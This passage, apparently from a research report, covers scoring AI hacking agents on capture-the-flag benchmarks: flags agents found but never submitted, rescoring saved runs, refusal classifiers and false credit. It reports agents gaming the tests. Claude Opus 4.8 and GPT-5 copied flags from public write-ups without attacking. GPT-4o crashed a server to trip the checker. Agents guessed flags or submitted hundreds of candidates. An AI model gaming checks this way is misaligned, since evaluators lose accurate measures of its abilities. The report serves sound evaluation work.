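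Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether fixing an error would have led to success or only to the next error. To find out, they would have to save the state of each run at the error, correct the error and continue, as METR did with its ten runs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, are less careful when they write that tool errors "account for" upwards of 50% of failed tasks. They cite the leaderboard paper as one of two sources, but that paper's figures show only that the errors were present.

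The leaderboard also had a problem similar to the unsubmitted flag. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Yangze Liu, 2026) examined the leaderboard's results on a benchmark in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The grader ran only if the conversation formally ended. The leaderboard's general-purpose agent often finished its work, sent a closing message and stopped, which didn't count as a formal ending. The grader scored only 51% of this agent's conversations, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. An agent built for the benchmark had 98% of its conversations graded.

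Liu graded the missing conversations under the benchmark's own rule. On tasks that use the booking database, the general agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap between the two agents. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, so it may include conversations in which the agent did very little. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%, and 23 ungraded conversations contained the correct change but had scored zero.

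### Sampling, classifiers and validation

Reading thousands of long transcripts in full is impractical, so evaluators read a sample and automate the rest. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws on experience at AISI, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. CAISI writes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that its contribution came partly from finding and fixing cases where agents cheated on its tests.

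Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling both passes and failures, including runs that hit a limit, contain tool errors or vary widely between attempts at the same task. A search for flags that were found but not submitted should probably start with a task that the agent solves on some attempts and not on others. The agent can evidently find that flag, so a failure near the turn limit is worth checking for an unsubmitted one.

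The simplest automatic check for refusals is a keyword search. When agents did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, Dubois and colleagues searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others that used different words. They then had a language model read each transcript and choose among four labels, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first this classifier sometimes began solving the challenge instead of grading the transcript, so they made its instructions clearer.

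AISI's classifier, GPT-4.1, read one message at a time because it gave less reliable answers when it read a whole transcript. Checking 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 attempts would cost around £2,100 per statement, though successful attempts are shorter and so cost less to check.

Checking only the transcripts a classifier flags can reveal false positives but not missed cases. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts and a reader agrees with 45, so its precision is 90%. The reader then checks 100 of the other 950 and finds two missed cases, which suggests about 19 among the 950. The classifier has therefore found 45 of roughly 64 cases, or 70%. Kapoor and colleagues measured only precision, which was between 87% and 100% for the three sets of labels they checked, and they did not check the tool-use label.

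Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing a classifier on transcripts that weren't used to develop it, then comparing how often the label appears in failed and successful runs before drawing any conclusion. A reviewer who reads only failures won't notice the faults that help agents. In a version of the flight-booking benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. But they had started with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks nearly always raises a score. METR gives the same warning about its seven excluded tasks.

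### Counting found-but-unsubmitted flags

Counting lost flags is easier than detecting refusals because the evaluator knows the exact string. No published standard exists for this count, but a workable procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside attempts that broke for reasons outside the agent's control, such as a server that never started, and report how many there were. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) draws the line sensibly: invalid tool calls and budgets that the agent itself used up still count as failures.
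2. Look up the real flag for each attempt, since some challenges generate a new one every time and others include a dummy.
3. Search every tool output for that flag and record the turn on which it first appears. Search the model's own text separately.
4. List the agent's submissions and the checker's verdicts, and compare the rejected ones with the flag to catch missing braces, extra words and checker faults.
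5. Sort the attempts by whether the flag appeared and whether the checker accepted a submission, then read every transcript in which it appeared without an accepted submission.

The search should cover only what the model received, because the raw log may include output that the harness cut. Logs can also contain the evaluator's material. Liu found that 68% of the 2,334 public records from the flight-booking benchmark listed actions the grader took to work out the right answer. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the full correct sequence. A search of similar CTF logs could find the flag in an attempt where the agent made no tool calls.

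For 200 invented attempts, the result might be:

| | Submission accepted | No submission accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flag appeared in a tool output | 80 | 12 |
| Flag didn't appear in a tool output | 3 | 105 |

The agent did not submit 12 of the 92 flags that appeared, or 13%. It scored 83 out of 200 (41.5%) and would have scored 95 (47.5%) if it had submitted all 12. An evaluator should report both the 13% and the six-point effect on the score, because the share of flags not submitted can be large even when the effect on the score is tiny.

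Three of the 83 accepted flags never appeared in a tool output, so the search missed them. The agent may have worked them out in its own text, assembled them from pieces or remembered them from training. The search has probably also missed a few flags that the agent had among the failures.

The number of turns successful agents take to submit a flag after it appears helps to explain the 12 losses. If they usually submit on the next turn, an agent whose run ended one turn after the flag appeared was probably cut off. An agent that continued for another 40 turns probably didn't recognise the flag, or tried to submit it in a way the harness couldn't read.

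### Flags that the search misses

An exact search misses encoded flags. In the invented challenge from the start of this report, the flag first reached the model in base64, as `ZmxhZ3t0aWRlX3RhYmxlc30=`, and a search for `flag{tide_tables}` would have found nothing until the agent decoded the flag a turn later. The evaluator can also search for common encodings of the flag. A base64 search needs three versions of the encoded flag, because base64 converts text in groups of three characters and the result depends on where in a group the flag begins.

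Whether an encoded flag counts as found depends on the challenge. Many cryptography challenges provide the encrypted flag at the start, so counting it would credit every agent that opened the file with finding the flag. It is better to report encoded matches separately and include only those that were one routine step from the readable flag.

A text search can also miss a flag that is split across lines. Some attacks extract a secret one character at a time, and an agent may print each character on its own line. A hex dump, a common way of displaying a file's raw contents, usually puts 16 characters on a line, so it would split the 17 characters of `flag{tide_tables}`. Removing line breaks before the search helps when each character is on its own line, but not with a hex dump, where other columns come between the pieces. A text search can't find a flag in an image, or one that appears only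 in reasoning that the developer hides from the log.

Even a perfect search of the transcripts would count only the losses that happen after the flag appears. The group of 105 includes attempts in which a parser garbled the exploit, as well as B4's refusals and A1's farewell letters. To find out how many of those attempts would have succeeded with a better harness, the evaluator has to change the harness and run them again.

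## Scoring the same runs by what the agent achieved

An evaluator can measure part of the drop in scores caused by the submission requirement without rerunning any agent. The evaluator scores the saved runs twice, once by whether the checker accepted a submission and once by whether the agent reached the goal. The agent's actions are the same under both rules, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference. Jin and colleagues used this design when they rescored short answers by content.

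The net difference can hide changes in both directions. In the 200 invented attempts above, scoring by whether the flag appeared in tool output would add the 12 lost flags but remove the three correct submissions whose flags no tool had printed, for a net gain of nine.

Rescoring also can't help when a command never ran. In *AIRTBench*, models had to put their code between an opening and a closing tag, and many got the tags wrong. QwQ 32B had a syntax error in 697 of 700 runs, compared with 20 of 700 for o3-mini. QwQ 32B solved almost nothing, and rescoring its runs would probably recover few flags.

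### Grading the files an agent leaves behind

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on software deployment, the work of turning finished code into a running service. In each of 136 tasks, the agent writes or repairs configuration files at the request of an invented client. It has four tools, including `submit`. The limits vary by task, from 35 to 55 tool calls (40 in 114 tasks) and from 20 to 35 minutes.

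When a run ends, the harness copies the configuration files, discards the live service, rebuilds it from those files in a clean environment and tests the result. It does this whether or not the agent submitted, so an agent that runs out of tool calls can still pass.

Seven models attempted each task once, for a total of 952 runs. A limit ended 226 of these runs, all but one because the agent ran out of tool calls. The files passed in 123 of the 226 (54%). The last column of the table subtracts those passes to show what the score would have been if the harness had required a submission.

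| Model | Runs that hit a limit | Passed anyway | Score as graded | Score if submission were required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 42 | 27 | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 15 | 72.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 2 | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 | 31 | 69.9% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44 | 26 | 66.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61 | 22 | 52.9% | 36.8% |
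| All | 226 | 123 | 67.1% | 54.2% |

If the scoring had required agents to submit the flag, Gemini 3.6 Flash would have dropped from first to fourth, and GPT-5.6 Luna would have risen from sixth to second. The two GPT models typically finished in about ten tool calls and almost always submitted, while Gemini 3.6 Flash typically used 35 calls.

The overall drop of 13 points probably overstates how much the submission requirement would lower scores in practice, because an agent that knew only submitted work counted might stop testing and submit sooner. The results don't show when each service first worked. One agent may have finished on call 15 and used its remaining calls to check its work, while another fixed the last fault on call 40. Grading a copy of the files after every call would distinguish these cases and identify agents that broke a working service just before the limit.

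When scoring doesn't require a submission, an agent may pass by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning empty replies would pass 38% of the airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark. Those tasks involved requests for changes that the rules forbade, and the checker tested only whether the database was unchanged. Ding and colleagues tested for this problem by grading the unmodified original files, which passed none of the 136 tasks.

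FDE-Bench tasks don't involve finding flags, so the 54% doesn't estimate how many hacking agents find a flag but hit a limit before submitting it. In deployment, the agent produces files that the client can use even if the agent never announces that it has finished. It is less clear that the work is finished when a flag has only appeared on a screen and scrolled past.

Some flag tasks come close to the deployment design. In *AICrypto* (2025), a cryptography benchmark, the agent saves the flag in `flag.txt`, and the harness compares that file with the answer when the agent asks for verification. An evaluator could make the same comparison at the end of every run. This would credit an agent that saved the flag but never asked for verification, though not one that printed the flag without saving it.

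### Credit for part of an attack

An agent that never reaches the flag may still have made progress. Cybench measures this progress with subtask questions, while *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) measures it from the logs. The paper uses public write-ups to divide each of ten challenges into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining administrator rights. One language model summarises the log, and a second marks each checkpoint as passed or failed. An agent that passes three of eight checkpoints scores 37.5%.

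Ten models attempted each challenge three times, with a cap of 60 turns. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had the highest average score, 35%, and the others scored between 5% and 22%. In preliminary tests, no agent had obtained the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so all-or-nothing scoring would have shown little or no difference between the models. The study did not include the most expensive models, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any it tested.

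The automatic marking agreed with human raters nearly as well as they agreed with one another, but only when a suitable model summarised the runs. Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Human raters reached 0.78 with one another, and the best pair of summarising and marking models reached 0.72 with the humans. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the marking.

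Al-Kaswan and colleagues concluded from the logs that most models could use basic tools to run commands, inspect files and gather information, but got stuck when they had to combine clues from several steps or abandon a plan that wasn't working. Some repeated the same failing command, and others got into an ordinary user's account and searched for the flag without first gaining the administrator rights they needed.

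This suggests that many failures come from real limits of the model, although the researchers don't give counts and used only one harness. The turn cap doesn't seem to explain these failures. MiniMax-M1 almost always hit the 60-turn cap, averaging 59.9 turns, but agents made most of their progress in the first 20 turns, so a few more would probably have added little.

Like the stages in *Reveree*, these checkpoints would identify unsubmitted flags only if the list recorded the flag's appearance and its submission separately.

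### Three ways to recover a flag

An evaluator of hacking agents can change the rules in three ways to give credit for flags that an agent found but didn't submit correctly. The harness can detect the flag in tool output or reserve a final turn for submission, or the checker can accept flags in slightly the wrong form. The table shows which failed runs would succeed under each change if the harness accepts only one submission.

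| How the run ended | Automatic detection | Tolerant matching | Reserved final turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag appeared on the last turn | Yes | No | Probably |
| The flag appeared in a long output and the agent missed it | Yes | No | Probably not |
| The agent submitted `tide_tables` without the wrapper | Yes, if a tool printed the full flag | Yes | No |
| The agent worked out the flag in its reasoning and ran out of turns | No | No | Probably |

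The harness in *Mako* plants a new random flag each time it builds a target, then automatically searches every tool result for that string. This detects any flag that appears intact in a tool result, even if the agent never notices it. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the agent knows it has succeeded. That matters if the evaluator wants to predict real attacks, because an attacker who doesn't notice a password can't use it.

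Detecting flags in tool output also misses those that the agent works out itself. Of the 1,056 recovered flags that Milner and colleagues studied, 127 (12%) first appeared in the model's reasoning, and human reviewers judged that the model had properly derived 115 of these. A harness that uses detection should therefore keep accepting submissions too.

Flag tasks often have strict format rules. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reproduces the system prompt from one of UK AISI's tasks, which tells the agent to submit the entire flag, not only the part in brackets, and to add no explanation. A tolerant checker would accept the part in brackets, or a sentence containing the flag. It would credit right answers submitted in the wrong format, but the score would no longer measure whether the agent follows the submission rules. Zhu and colleagues consider breaking a stated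 format a true failure.

They also warn that a checker that searches for the answer inside a longer text may reward an agent for listing every possibility. In the customer-service benchmark, an agent could pass a few tasks by returning the whole database. A hacking agent could likewise submit all 3,000 lines of a program's output, one of which is the flag. A safer checker would ignore spaces and quotation marks, accept a flag without its wrapper, and reject any submission that contains more than one candidate.

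A submitted flag with a missing letter is harder to judge. If the flag is 32 random characters and the agent gets 31 right, it has certainly seen the flag, whereas something like `flag{tide_table}` could be a lucky guess. But a password with a missing character doesn't work, so a score that accepts near misses measures whether the agent reached the secret, not whether it could use it.

With a reserved final turn, the harness calls the model once more when the budget runs out and offers only the `submit` tool. In the earlier ten-turn calculation, 19.4% of runs found the flag but failed to submit it. If the output on the reserved turn is also valid 90% of the time, that turn recovers 17.4 points and raises the score from 73.6% to 91.0%. An ordinary limit of 11 turns would give the same score on that task, but on a longer task the agent could use the extra turn to keep searching instead of submitting.

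A reserved turn helps only if the agent still has the flag in its context and recognises it, so it won't help if the harness has trimmed the flag from the context. The score also stops measuring whether the agent can manage its budget. Agents that have found nothing may use the turn to guess, so the log should mark these submissions separately.

### Flags the agent did not earn

Rescoring saved runs can also measure the opposite error, in which an agent gets credit without carrying out the attack. Milner and colleagues traced the source of each of their 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of them, the agent had executed an attack before the flag appeared, and for 10.9% it had derived the flag by reasoning. For the remaining 16.2%, they found neither an attack nor a derivation.

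When the researchers credited only executed attacks, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6% (apparently percentage points). That drop overstates false credit because the rule also rejects the derived flags. The unsupported flags alone account for about 12% of all attempts.

Most of these cases resulted from flaws in the challenges. In 151, the flag was exposed where the agent could read it, and 17 involved a remembered flag or an outside source. In one of those 17, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target of a Cybench challenge, so it went to the organisers' public code repository and found a write-up that included the flag. The agent hadn't performed any of the attack described in the write-up.

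In late 2025, CAISI found the same behaviour in its own Cybench logs. GPT-5 had used online write-ups to solve challenges three times, and o3 had done so once. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched it for the letters that begin the flag, and submitted the result on its next turn. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left a flag in a configuration file that agents could open. CAISI's review may have missed other cases, but successful cheating appeared rare on most of its benchmarks.

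A checker that monitors the target instead of the agent's submissions can also give false credit. On a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, one task required the agent to send a specially built request to trap a server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent an unlimited stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The checker detected that the server was down and awarded the point.

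### When automatic detection credits the wrong flag

Suppose a challenge has a real flag on a server and a dummy flag in the source files that the agent receives, as Cybench's MOTP task does. Four agents attempt it, and only the first carries out the attack. The table shows which of three kinds of detector would give each agent credit.

| What the agent did | Any string shaped like a flag | Exact match with a fixed flag | Exact match with a new flag for each run |
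|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the server and printed its flag | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opened the source files and saw the dummy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Downloaded a write-up from the original competition | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opened a settings file into which the harness had copied the flag | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total credit** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

The first detector is too loose. Exact matching stops it from counting the dummy flag, and generating a new flag for each run makes the downloaded one useless. Neither change stops an agent from getting credit for a flag it reads in the settings file, because the harness copies the new flag there too. *Mako* puts the chance of false credit with a random 128-bit flag at no more than 2^−128, but that figure accounts only for guessed and memorised flags, not leaked ones.

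Requiring a submission would not prevent credit for the downloaded flag, since the agent could submit it. But automatic detection can make the problem worse if the harness stops the run as soon as the flag appears. An agent that opened the write-up only for a hint would then get the point before it could attack the server, and the evaluator would never learn whether its attack would have worked.

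New flags don't stop an agent from copying the method in a public write-up, so an evaluator who wants to measure unaided ability also has to block access to write-ups. In *CTFusion*, web search nearly doubled an agent's score, and several of the submitted flags came from public solutions.

Unsupported flags are difficult to filter out afterwards. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector that looked for suspicious keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags, but also 28.2% of those that followed a real attack. A command that prints the readable text in a program, for example, can be proper analysis in one challenge and a shortcut in another.

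A script can also print a flag without having computed it. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes invalid competition entries in which a script appeared to work through the attack, then printed a hard-coded flag. A detector would find that flag in the tool output and award the point. Having the target server record when it releases the flag would partly solve this, because it would exclude flags from write-ups, memory and local files.

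### One submission or many

AIRTBench set no tight limit on flag submissions, and its 12 models made 73,182 failed attempts. GPT-4.5 averaged 1.7 failed attempts per run and DeepSeek R1 averaged 24.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 803 in a single run of at most 100 turns, so it must have sent many of them in batches. The platform rejected all of these attempts, including plainly invented flags, so they earned no credit.

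The number of possible flags determines whether so many attempts make a lucky guess likely. The table compares one guess with 803 different guesses, assuming every possible flag is equally likely.

| Type of flag | Possible flags | Chance with one guess | Chance with 803 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 random bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Known words plus eight random hexadecimal characters | 4.3 billion | 1 in 4.3 billion | About 1 in 5 million |
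| Four digits | 10,000 | 0.01% | 8% |
| One of 1,000 likely phrases | 1,000 | 0.1% | 80% |

Limiting an agent to one submission adds little protection when flags are long and random, because they are almost impossible to guess. Readable flags can also be safe from guessing if they are complicated enough. CAISI found that every model it checked had tried to guess Cybench flags, some of them in a majority of attempts, and none had succeeded. Zhu and colleagues also judged those flags too complex to guess.

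However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved one AIRTBench challenge after 71 failed submissions, and a one-submission limit would have scored that success as zero. Claude was the only model to solve the challenge, which it did in 40% of its runs. The flag was too long to guess, so Claude didn't succeed that way. But if a challenge releases its flag in return for a short answer, an agent could guess the answer, however long the flag is.

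A one-submission limit lowers scores more when a task includes dummy flags. Suppose an agent would eventually find the real flag in half of its runs, but in a fifth of those it sees the dummy first and submits it. It scores 40% with one submission and 50% with several. The 40% partly reflects the agent's judgement about which flag is real, while the 50% includes help from the checker, because a rejected flag shows the agent that it should keep looking. An attacker with a stolen password gets similar help, because trying the password shows whether it works, at least until the account locks.

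I would prefer to allow many submissions when the flag is long and random, and to report how many were wrong. If a flag is easy to guess, adding random characters is better than limiting submissions, because a limit also penalises agents that make a typing error. When the answer has to be short, as with a port number or a date, a tight limit is probably the best option left.

An evaluator can calculate a first-submission score and a final score from the same runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did in work outside security. But the first-submission score may be lower than the score in a true one-submission test, because an agent has less reason to check its flag before submitting it when wrong answers carry no penalty.
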